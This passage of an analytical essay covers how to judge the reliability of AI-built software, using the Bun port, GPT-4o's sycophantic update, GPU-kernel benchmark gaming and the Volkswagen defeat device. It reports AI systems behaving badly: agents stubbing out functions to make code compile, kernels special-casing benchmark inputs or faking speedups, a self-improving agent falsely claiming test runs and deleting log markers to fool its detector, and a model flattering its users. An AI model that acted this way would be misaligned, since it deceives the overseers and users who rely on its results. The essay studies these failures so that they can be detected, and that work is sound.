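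Copies also share their circumstances. If a network failure or an unusual news story confuses one copy, it will probably confuse the others on the same day, so 26 copies don't provide 26 separate histories. If they always failed together, they would provide only one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives cautious bounds that allow for an assessor's doubts about independence. An assessor who counts parallel hours should use such bounds, because the plain rule of three assumes independence.

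Nor do more copies help with failures that nobody notices, since 26 copies only produce 26 times as many unrecorded wrong answers.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. People download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner began writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner now works there. Between 3 and 14 May 2026, he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do this.

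Bun had a steady stream of crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the errors that cause them. Sumner and Claude wrote a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and up to 64 instances of Claude then translated the files one by one, staying as close to the original as possible. Two other instances reviewed each change. They saw the new code but not the reasoning behind it, and their only task was to find problems in the code. When Sumner asked the agents to make everything compile, they began replacing difficult functions with empty ones, and he had to change their instructions.

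Sumner had a great advantage because the team had written Bun's tests in a language that both versions could run. On one Linux system, the test suite had 60,624 tests containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. He merged the port once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody deleted or skipped a test, and that he confirmed by hand that the tests were running.

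These results showed that the two versions behaved alike in the situations the tests covered, but they differed elsewhere. By 8 July, Sumner's team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced. In one case, the agents had put a necessary step inside a debugging check. Rust leaves such checks out of the version that users receive, so the step ran only for developers.

Another fault shows how a change can affect old code that nobody meant to touch. An agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original program used 2,048. This reduced the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more. A counting error from the original Zig code, harmless while the limit was in the millions, also began to crash the program at the lower limit. Years of trouble-free use of that code in the Zig version would therefore have been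 no evidence about the Rust version.

But the new version also fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the old one. Some of the fixes came from later work that Rust made easier. Prisma, a company that makes database tools, ran the same script on both versions. The old one passed 900 mebibytes of memory after about 96 repetitions, while the new one peaked at roughly 118 mebibytes in 4,096 repetitions.

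Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy a month later, found the names of 563 Rust source files, and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices. Sumner's team has also tested Bun's parsers, which read program text and data files, with random input about 100 billion times and made around 15 corrections as a result.

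The first stable release in Rust, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August with many new features. The next release, on 4 September, fixed 202 issues. Its notes list at least five of these as regressions, things that worked before 1.4.0 and broke in it. One stopped Bun on Apple computers from finding some addresses on private networks. It is unclear from the notes whether the port or the new features caused these five, so they can't simply be added to the 19.

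Nineteen known faults is about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, which is impressive for a change of this size and speed. Most of the evidence comes from an employee of the company that sells the model, although the tests by Prisma and Willison support parts of it. The port suggests that a very large AI-written change can preserve some of what people knew about a program. But it was an unusually favourable case, because the old program defined the right behaviour, thousands of tests already existed, and the man in charge had known the code for five years. He read a lot of the two versions side by side, and he says that anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. When an agent builds a new feature from a one-paragraph request, there is no older version to match.

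### An update that passed its checks

The tests for Bun could settle whether most answers were right. Such tests are much harder to write for a chatbot's manner, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were talking to in early 2025. GPT-4o had been in service for nearly a year when OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

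The combined update also did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good sense, and it went ahead with the release.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

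The model kept its name and was probably as useful as before for most requests, but nearly a year of use could not show how sycophantic the new version would be. OpenAI's early explanation was that the changes had together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An assessor who was 90% confident that the update was no worse could have cited good test results, but she would have been wrong about sycophancy, which nobody had measured.

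The case also supports the argument for heavy use, since public use exposed within days a fault that the small trial had missed. A subtler change in the model's advice might have gone unnoticed for much longer. As far as OpenAI's account shows, people chose these changes, so this loss of evidence can happen without AI design. Still, because they knew the recipe, they could name a likely cause within about a week.

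### What each owner can still count

The bank can keep most of its record if it knows its history of changes. The 0.03% bound for the payments program assumed that nobody had altered the program in 27 years. If the last patch was 300 nights ago and nobody can say what it affected, a strict assessor would count only the nights since then, and the 95% bound would rise to 1%. To defend a lower bound, the bank can replay the old nights on a copy of the patched program and check whether the results match, provided it has stored the old payments and totals. If each night takes one minute to process, replaying all 10,000 would take a week. The replay won't cover whatever new situation the patch was for, so somebody still has to test that separately.

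The kernel's record starts again every two weeks, because the winning candidate may have little in common with the kernel it replaces. This loss is less serious because the company can repeat its three million comparisons on each new version in under an hour. It can do so because the reference program gives the kernel a fixed definition, of the kind Lehman exempted from his law. The company can also keep a record of the procedure that produces the kernels. After a year in which all 26 installed kernels worked, the next would have a 1 in 28 chance of failing if nothing else were known about it. That record goes out of date when the company switches to a new agent or changes the tests.

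The laboratory can carry very little of the old model's record over to its successor. Its supervisors can't tell which behaviours the agents' choices affected, so they have no good basis for a figure like 90%, even if the new model scores higher than the old one on every benchmark. At a million requests a day, the new model would soon build up a large record of the failures that people can recognise. But if the laboratory replaces it after seven weeks, that record of 49 million requests will cover a model no longer in service.

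## Checking whether the system was optimized against its tests

Without a record to go on, people approve a new version mainly on its test results. A pass is weaker evidence if the same tests guided the search for that version. The more wrong candidates the search produced, the weaker the evidence is.

### Why a pass means less after a search

Suppose a test accepts every correct program and also accepts 1% of wrong ones. Each wrong program that gets through is a false pass. If c is the share of programs that are correct before the test, and f is the share of wrong programs that the test accepts, then the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

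(1 − c)f / (c + (1 − c)f)

An experienced programmer might get this kind of program right 80% of the time. Of 1,000 such programs, 800 would be correct and 200 wrong. The test accepts all 800 correct programs and two of the wrong ones, so a program that passes has about a 0.25% chance of being wrong.

Now suppose an agent writes 10,000 candidates, of which only 1% are correct. The test accepts the 100 correct ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. If the company installs one of these 199 at random, it has about a 50% chance of being wrong. The test is just as good as before, and nobody has tried to cheat. When the programmer's program passed the test, the result was reassuring mostly because the program was probably correct before she tested it.

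Good agents are right far more than 1% of the time. If a test is known to let through 1% of wrong programs and half of the candidates are correct, only about 1% of the accepted ones are wrong. But if only 2% of all candidates passed that test, about half of those passes are probably false. An assessor should therefore ask how many candidates failed, which the agent's logs ought to show.

The odds get worse if the company installs the fastest candidate, because skipping work makes a program faster. Suppose 5% of the false passes skip enough work to beat every correct candidate. With 99 false passes, the chance that at least one beats them all is 1 − 0.95^99, or more than 99%, so the winner is almost certainly wrong. In a search a tenth of the size, with about ten false passes, that chance is 40%. Using more computing power for the search can therefore make the winner less trustworthy, unless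 the company also improves the test. These figures treat the candidates as independent. In practice, agents often keep revising one candidate, so a shortcut that passes the test once may survive in every later version.

### Selection, training and responses to testing

So far the test has only been used to choose among finished programs, which is selection on the test. Testing many programs creates many more chances for a misleadingly high score, even though the rate of such scores stays the same. Selection then favours the programs with high scores, whatever produced them.

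Training on the test goes further, because the test results change the model that writes the programs. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained on 180 problems from KernelBench, a public set of kernel-writing tasks. Its developers found reward hacking "prevalent". For example, the model would copy the reference program instead of writing a kernel, and they had to add strict rules against this. Training also raised the share of correct kernels from 56% to 82%, although the developers measured this on problems from the same benchmark.

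Scaling Intelligence Lab's *Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs* describes a similar arrangement. A model writes four kernels for each task and gets a reward for each one that passes, in proportion to its measured speedup. The reward stops growing at a speedup of 3x, so a kernel with a fake speedup of 100x gets no more than one with a real speedup of 3x. The cap limits how much the model can gain by faking a speedup, but faking one can still raise its reward.

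Training can raise f, the share of wrong programs that pass, because rewarding a false pass makes the model more likely to produce others like it. If f rose from 1% to 20%, then even a model that was right 80% of the time would have about 5% of its passes wrong, instead of 0.25%. An assessor who measured f before the training would not know that it had risen.

Passing a test shows little about how a system behaves elsewhere if the system behaves differently when it is being tested. Some AI models can recognise that they are probably being evaluated, and may act differently then than in ordinary use.

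### How Volkswagen's software recognised its test

Conventional software can behave differently when it is being tested if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen's engineers did. To sell a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer had to show that the car emitted little nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that damages the lungs. In the official test, the car ran on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed schedule of speeds that manufacturers knew in advance.

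The engine software monitored steering wheel position, speed, engine running time, and air pressure. A car that follows the test schedule while nobody turns the wheel is almost certainly on rollers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully, but on the road it made them much less effective.

In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars in ordinary driving. The researchers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California. Two were Volkswagens that had passed the laboratory test, in which a car is driven on rollers. On the road, the Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, depending on the route, and the Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within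 the limit.

The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled its cars that December for a software update, but they still emitted too much on the road when California's regulator retested them. The company admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next year's models. The US Environmental Protection Agency said about 482,000 cars in the United States were affected, with emissions up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

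Old, human-written software can pass a test for years without doing what the test was meant to ensure. That case was an exception, though, because people had to decide to break the law, write the extra code and keep quiet about it. US courts later sent two of those involved to prison, and most programmers have no reason to take that risk. The temptation is greater when a product can't be sold until it passes one known test. Seven makers of heavy diesel engines, for example, had already settled similar accusations with the US government in 1998. An assessor of legacy software should ask about cheating where such a test existed, but has little reason to suspect it in a bank's payments program.

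Schneier on Security's *When AIs Start Hacking* argued in 2021 that AI would make cheating like Volkswagen's less exceptional. An AI system told to maximise performance and pass the test could arrive at the same design without knowing, as a human engineer would, that it was cheating, and its owners might be delighted with the result. At the time, most known examples of AI doing this came from simulated environments such as games, but evidence from working software has appeared since.

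### Winners that recognised the benchmark

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 write kernels for Apple chips, covering 10 scientific tasks and 12 cryptographic ones. In each round, a model received the best kernel so far with its results and proposed a revision. A program kept the revision if it scored higher on a few visible settings, such as particular grid sizes. The instructions asked for kernels that worked with any setting, and nobody told the models to game the score. After the search, Gallego measured each winning kernel on one setting the search had not used.

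In 53 runs, the winning kernel was at least 5% faster than the starting kernel on the visible settings. In 16 of these runs (30%), the gain did not carry over to the hidden setting. In nine of the 16, the kernel was tuned for the settings in the test at the expense of other settings. In one of those nine, Opus 4.7 added a separate code path for inputs with d = 2, which its explanation called "the benchmark case". The resulting kernel ran about eight times as fast as the starting kernel when d was 2, but 10% slower when d was 3. Like Volkswagen's software, the kernel checked a few values and behaved differently if they matched the test.

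Another of the nine had no such check in its code. Opus 4.7 had rewritten a routine, which doubled the kernel's speed in the visible setting, where it used the routine three times. In the hidden setting, the kernel used the routine 15 times, ran short of the chip's fastest memory, and became about three times slower than before. Someone reading the code for suspicious conditions would find none, because the search had tuned the kernel to the benchmark without adding any reference to it.

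The 30% failure rate overstates the problem. Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the chip was already at its limit, so no kernel could have run faster. Ten others ran within about 12% of the starting kernel's speed on the hidden setting. The other four of the 53 winners were clearly worse than the kernels they would have replaced. Two gave wrong answers and two were three to four times slower. The two that gave wrong answers had looked like some of the greatest successes, with speedups of about 11x and 37x on the visible settings. Most winners carried over to the hidden setting, including some for which it differed greatly from the visible ones.

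### Kernels that passed and were wrong

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with an automatic search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. According to the announcement, quoted in Import AI (2025), some of these kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the same operations in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for building neural networks. Outsiders soon tried to reproduce the results, and one reported that a kernel with a very large claimed speedup was about three times slower than the original.

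Sakana then admitted that its system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. According to an update in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), this let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The company promised to revise its claims. Its follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, covering much of the range Sakana had first announced as real.

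Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains KernelBench, describes one way this can happen. The test runs the reference program, which leaves the right answer in the computer's memory. It then runs a kernel that does nothing, reads the same memory, and passes the kernel because the right answer is still there. No working kernel can be faster than one that does nothing, so a search for the fastest passing kernel will pick it.

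Such blatant cases are fairly easy to fix. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) examines how many subtler errors get through, using 2,638 kernels from a public collection that another group's system had already accepted. The usual test runs a kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size and accepts it if the output is close to the reference. Shah and Shrestha also tried other sizes, extreme values and repeated runs, and found at least one violation in 62.1% of the kernels.

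Whether some of these results count as violations depends on how much rounding error one tolerates, but 39.5% of the kernels broke a rule that involves no such judgement. Most of them returned an ordinary number where the original program would have returned infinity or "not a number", a marker for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. That matters if engineers rely on the marker to notice that a training run has gone wrong, but not if such values never occur. Excluding violations of this kind, the share falls to 8.7%, which is a better estimate of how many kernels would cause trouble in ordinary use, but still far too high for software that people accept without reading.

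The collection consists of worked examples for training models to write kernels, so a model trained on it may learn the errors too. If the model's developers use the same loose test, they won't notice.

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing checking programs on 716 kernels. Of the kernels that a program accepted and the researchers could judge, between 51.7% and 66.9% failed the researchers' own audit, depending on the program. These figures don't show how often AI-written kernels are wrong, because the sample included kernels that the researchers had built as controls. A kernel could also fail for using a library that the task had ruled out, or for reporting a false running time, even if its answers were right. The audit's results closely matched the judgments of people who reviewed 120 of the kernels without seeing those results.

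### When the system can change its own score

These kernels all exploited a test that someone else had set up, but an agent that can edit its own code may also be able to change the measurement. In 2025, researchers from Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites itself and keeps the versions that do better on programming problems. Over one search, its success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software.

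The agent sometimes claimed to have run tests that it hadn't run. The researchers tried to have it fix this fault, and scored each version by markers in its log that showed which tools it had actually used. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, although the researchers had told it not to. This stopped the detector from finding false claims, but the version hadn't learned to avoid making them. The researchers discovered this because they had kept every version and could see what had changed. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* calls this kind of reward hacking a central failure of systems that improve their own code.

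Cheating also makes a model's capability hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. METR didn't regard the figures as robust. The largest is about 24 times the smallest, so an assessor who sees only one learns little about the model without knowing how the cheating was counted.

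### Hidden tests and how they wear out

Careful developers keep some tests hidden from the search, which works quite well at first. *Metal-Sci* (2026), Gallego's earlier paper, found that one hidden setting per task was enough to expose kernels that had scored as clear improvements on the visible tests. One kernel ran nearly three times as fast as the original on grids of up to 128 points a side, but about four times slower than the original on a grid of 256.

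Gallego's instructions for three of the cryptographic tasks accidentally revealed the hidden test setting. Gemini wrote a separate code path for one of these settings, and its kernel ran almost 16 times as fast as the starting version on that test. After Gallego removed the settings from the instructions and reran the tasks, none of the winning kernels had a code path like this. On the hidden setting, one of GPT-5.5's kernels dropped from 2.3 times the starting version's speed to about two-thirds of that version's speed. The overall share of winners that passed did not change, though, so a leak doesn't make every kernel look better than it is.

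A setting can also leak because it is easy to guess. If a cryptographic standard allows only two values, a model can write a route for each without being told which one the test uses. Gallego recommends hiding something that a kernel can't list in advance. In one task, the visible data was evenly spread and the hidden data was heavily concentrated on a few values. No winner had a special route for concentrated data, and speedups of 8.4 and 6.9 fell to 1.2 and 1.0 on the hidden data.

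A hidden test protects less the more often developers consult it, even if its cases stay secret. Each time they learn whether a new version beat the last one on the test, they gain one bit of information about it, which a search can use. Gallego shows that after k such answers about a test with N cases, the score can exceed the true performance by an amount proportional to √(k/N). Developers who consult the test four times as often therefore need four times as many cases to keep the same protection. This is a worst case, and it assumes that programs can recognise individual test cases, but many of the winning kernels did something close to that.

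### Fresh tests, physical limits and real use

A search can't exploit a test written after it has picked its winner. If the winner has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the new test accepts 1% of wrong programs, passing it lowers that chance to about 1%. But the two tests must have different weaknesses. If the new test would accept half of the wrong programs that passed the old one, the chance falls only to about 33%.

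What the company does when the winner fails also matters. The obvious next step is to try the runner-up, then the next, until one passes. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) did something similar with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, it reviewed the kernels marked correct, from the fastest down, until it found one that neither gamed the test nor merely called PyTorch.

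That is reasonable when few of the top candidates are false passes. But suppose all 99 false passes from the earlier example are faster than the 100 correct candidates. The company would try the false passes first, and the chance that at least one of them passes the fresh test is 1 − 0.99^99, or 63%. Trying one candidate after another turns the fresh test into another round of selection, so it is safer to find out why the winner passed the old test, repair that test, and search again.

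The company should also measure how often its test is fooled. Shah and Shrestha wrote 19 deliberately broken kernels, each with a different trick, and confirmed that their checks rejected all of them. This is useful, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, 19 rejections out of 19 show only that f is probably below about 15%. To support a figure below 1%, the test would have to reject about 300 broken programs without missing any, and the result would still cover only the kinds of fault that somebody had thought of.

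Physics provides a check that needs no secrets. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of 235 kernel problems from Nvidia, calculate the shortest time in which a chip could do each task:

shortest time = max(calculations ÷ calculation speed, data moved ÷ memory speed)

One of Lin and colleagues' examples has to move about 126 megabytes of data, which takes at least 0.016 milliseconds on the chip they used. The calculations take at least 0.06 milliseconds, so a kernel timed at less than that has probably skipped some of the work. When agents worked on the whole set of problems, the researchers' checks for reward hacking flagged 14.5% of submissions. Some kernels had computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned a copy of it during the timed run.

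This limit catches only impossible speeds. If the original program takes 0.6 milliseconds, the limit exposes any claimed speedup above 10 but not a fake speedup of 5. Lin and colleagues found that kernels ten times faster than PyTorch could still be more than ten times slower than the limit, so even a large fake speedup can go undetected. The limit can also flag an honest kernel, because the formula ignores the values in the data, and a kernel may legitimately save time when many of them are the same.

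Engineers at the software company Databricks combine several of these methods. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin say they spent their early effort on the checker because writing candidates took little effort. They hide some tests, time each winner again, and flag speedups of more than about 100 times. Their system produced kernels 1.8 to 5.2 times faster than the best available ones. These figures are far more believable than Sakana's first ones, though Databricks has published no outside check of them.

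Stricter checks can leave more tasks without an accepted kernel. When Li, Song and colleagues used their audit to choose one kernel for each of 232 tasks, it accepted a kernel for only 62 of them. At most two of the 62 were unsafe. The six existing programs found a kernel for between 40% and 90% of the tasks, but 15% to 40% of their choices were unsafe. A company that wants a faster kernel every two weeks may not like a checker that rejects every candidate for most tasks.

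Instruments in the car exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust emissions on ordinary roads, a test the software had not been built to pass. Measuring results in real use also works for AI systems if someone can tell a good result from a bad one, but it stops working once developers train on those measurements. For example, after OpenAI rewarded GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up ratings, those ratings were no longer an independent sign of quality.

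### How the three systems came to pass

The payments program raises little concern here. Its programmers tried only a handful of versions and had no reason to make it recognise a test. Nobody picked it from thousands of candidates because it had run without errors, so its service record is good evidence within the limits already described. That would change if the bank asked an agent to rewrite the program and kept trying until a version reproduced all 10,000 nights, because that version would have been selected to match them. The bank should instead keep 2,000 randomly chosen nights out of the search and run the finished program on them once. If every total matched, the 95% upper bound on the program's failure rate would be 0.15% for similar nights.

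The kernel is close to the worst case in the arithmetic. With 10,000 candidates in each fortnightly contest, 260,000 a year have a chance to exploit the same weakness in the fixed tests. If the search used the same inputs as the three million comparisons, those comparisons can't show that the error rate is at most one in a million. After picking the winner, the company should test it on new inputs, with sizes and kinds of data that the agent couldn't have listed, and compare its speed with the physical limit. This takes an hour or two because the reference program can supply the correct answers. If the winner fails, the engineers should look for the weakness in the old tests before they consider another candidate.

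For the successor model, the agents used test scores both to choose the recipe and to train the model, and the finished model may behave differently when it is being tested. Even without cheating, its scores are probably too high. Suppose the agents tried 500 changes that made no real difference, and that chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 500 would appear to gain about three points. People have had this problem for years when tuning models against benchmarks, but agents can try many more changes than people can, and nobody reads most of them.

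The laboratory can't calculate a physical limit on how helpful or honest a model could be, and it has no reference program, so it needs test questions that outsiders write after training has finished. It should use these questions only once and say how it counted any attempts in which the model cheated. Good answers would show only how the model behaves on tests, so people would still have to check a sample of its answers in ordinary use. The laboratory would also have to keep the results of those checks out of the next model's training.

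## Choosing safeguards when nobody understands the system

Fresh tests and samples of real answers help an owner estimate how often a system fails. The owner also needs ways to limit the harm when it does. Banks and governments have done this for decades with legacy software, mostly using methods that work without anyone understanding the program. But each method depends on some other condition that an AI-built system may not meet.

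### Leaving the system unchanged

The simplest safeguard is to leave a working system alone. This assumes that the owner decides when the system changes and that its surroundings stay much the same. The bank runs the payments program on its own machines, so it decides when the program changes, but the program's surroundings still change.

A company that builds a product on a commercial AI model usually has less control. The model runs on its developer's machines, and the developer decides how long to keep it there. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a public model is retired, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after releasing it. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5 and o3 for business customers on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and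 o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) adds that the shutdown includes versions that customers had trained further.

A failed request at least alerts the customer. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google planned to redirect requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones from 1 December. A customer's product could then start giving different answers without the customer changing anything. According to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), this can also happen with some of OpenAI's model names, which refer to a level of capability rather than one fixed model.

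A company that needs a fixed model can download one with public weights and run it itself. It then has the same control as the bank, but its users' requests will still change. The kernel would be easier to leave alone than the payments program or a model, because its calculation stays the same. The company replaces it every two weeks only to make it faster.

### Limiting what the system can reach

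Owners also limit what an old program connects to. To do this well, they need to know every way the program can affect anything else. The bank's program produces a list of payments and a total, so a small separate program could hold any list with an unusually large total until a person has checked it. This works even if the bank doesn't understand the code, and the payments program will never look for a way around the limit.

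An automatic search may get around a limit by accident, as happened when kernels passed a test by reading the correct answer from memory. The company can restrict the memory its kernel uses, but that doesn't show whether the kernel's results are correct.

The laboratory can withhold passwords, payment systems and internet access from the successor model, but it can't withhold the model's answers from users, because those answers are the product. Bad medical advice can harm someone who follows it even if the model has no access to any other computer. Code that the model writes can also bypass the limits, because it may later run with all the permissions of whoever installs it.

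### Keeping the old version

After a change, an owner can run the old and new versions side by side for a while. The bank could compare their totals every night for a month and hold back the payments if the totals differed. Safety engineers have used a permanent version of this. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish railway system in which two separately written programs controlled the signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs' outputs differed.

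That works because a disagreement is easy to detect and stopping the trains is safe. The kernel's owner can similarly compare the kernel's output with that of the slower reference program, and use the reference output if they differ. Two language models, however, nearly always word their answers differently, and deciding whether the difference matters takes judgement. The laboratory could have the successor model refuse to answer whenever the old model disagrees, but it would then refuse many questions that it had answered better than the old model.

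Operators can also return to the old version, as OpenAI did after GPT-4o's sycophantic update. This works if somebody notices the failure, the old version still suits the conditions it runs in, and the harm can be reversed. The bank can reinstall last month's program, but it must still recover any payments that went to the wrong people.

The laboratory can stop the successor model's bad answers by restoring the previous model. Restoring it doesn't fix code the successor has already written for customers, or training data it has produced for the next model. If the faulty model helped to design its replacement, the laboratory may have to discard the replacement too. The laboratory therefore needs records of which models worked on which others.

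### Calling back someone who knows the system

In April 2020, after pandemic lockdowns caused a surge in unemployment claims, Governor Phil Murphy of New Jersey publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL. The state's benefits system ran on computers more than 40 years old. Volunteers could read the language, but most had never seen the state's programs and would have had to work out the reasons behind the code themselves. The appeal depended only on enough people outside the government still knowing COBOL.

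That may not hold for future AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automation could reduce researchers' hands-on work until they lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. A laboratory in trouble could then appeal for experts and find that most of them had lost the same knowledge after years of supervising agents.

Calling back the actual author can be much more useful. In *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits describes how a tool he had written crashed for a user. The user asked Claude for help, and Claude blamed a function that repeatedly calls itself, which can exhaust a computer's memory, and submitted a detailed rewrite. The engineer at first found the explanation plausible. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output. He knew that real inputs would make the function call itself only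 a few times, and after some minutes of debugging he traced the crash to two files whose names differed only in capital letters. The tool's tests also failed after the rewrite, so someone new to the code would have known that something was wrong, but might have taken longer to find the cause.

### Calling back an AI author

An AI model that wrote a system may still exist after the model has left service. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Including internal models matters because the agents that build a model may never be released publicly. Anthropic also says it will interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and keep the transcripts.

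The promise covers storage but not access. Anthropic explains that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. Paying subscribers can still use that model and others can apply for access, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic isn't committing to do the same for every model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* points out that the storage promise could end if the company does, and suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over.

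An old model would have to read its logs to answer questions about a past job, and a newer model could read them just as well. But with the old weights, the laboratory can run an experiment that nobody could perform on a retired programmer. It can give the old agent its log up to the moment of a decision, leave out one piece of information, and see whether the agent decides differently.

The laboratory would have to rerun the agent many times because, as Trail of Bits notes, a model often writes different code when it gets the same request twice. If the agent picks a certain mixture of training data in 90 of 100 reruns when its log includes a particular benchmark result, but in only 20 of 100 when that result is missing, the result probably influenced the original decision. To be able to run this test later, the laboratory must store the agent's weights, its complete logs and the software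 tools it used.

### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

An owner who can't reach the system's author can ask for a second opinion. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, so that one reviewer missing a fault doesn't change the chance that the other misses it, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of faults get past both. If they always miss the same faults, 10% get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

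Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Let φ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The share of faults that both reviewers miss is then

0.1 × 0.1 + φ × 0.1 × 0.9

If the correlation between their errors (φ) is 0.39, both miss 4.5% of faults, more than four times as many as if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation among language models' errors on a different task, so the 4.5% is only an illustration. But it is reasonable to expect some correlation, because some faults are harder to see than others.

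Some engineers hoped to make software reliable through N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the versions vote on each result. The method works best if the versions rarely fail at the same time. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of whether separately written versions fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification without discussing it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

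Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, compared with about 127 expected if the failures had been independent, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two of those tests, eight versions failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one version. For example, several students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle. The points are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases.

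Shared education doesn't seem to explain the result, because versions from both universities shared faults. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be difficult for everybody. They also suggest that compilers and tests may remove one person's odd mistakes more easily than common misconceptions. If so, faults that survive testing are especially likely to get past a second reviewer.

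The experiment used one fairly small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless.

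### Whether AI reviewers are more independent

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. In it, 23 models each wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 versions passed the 200 tests. On a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many had made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different languages or agents from different makers did not eliminate the shared failures.

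Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for groups of three that voted. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because one very bad version caused more than half of all the single-version failures. Without it, the single-version average would have been about 173. Voting protects well against one unusually bad program, but poorly when two of the three share a mistake.

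Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

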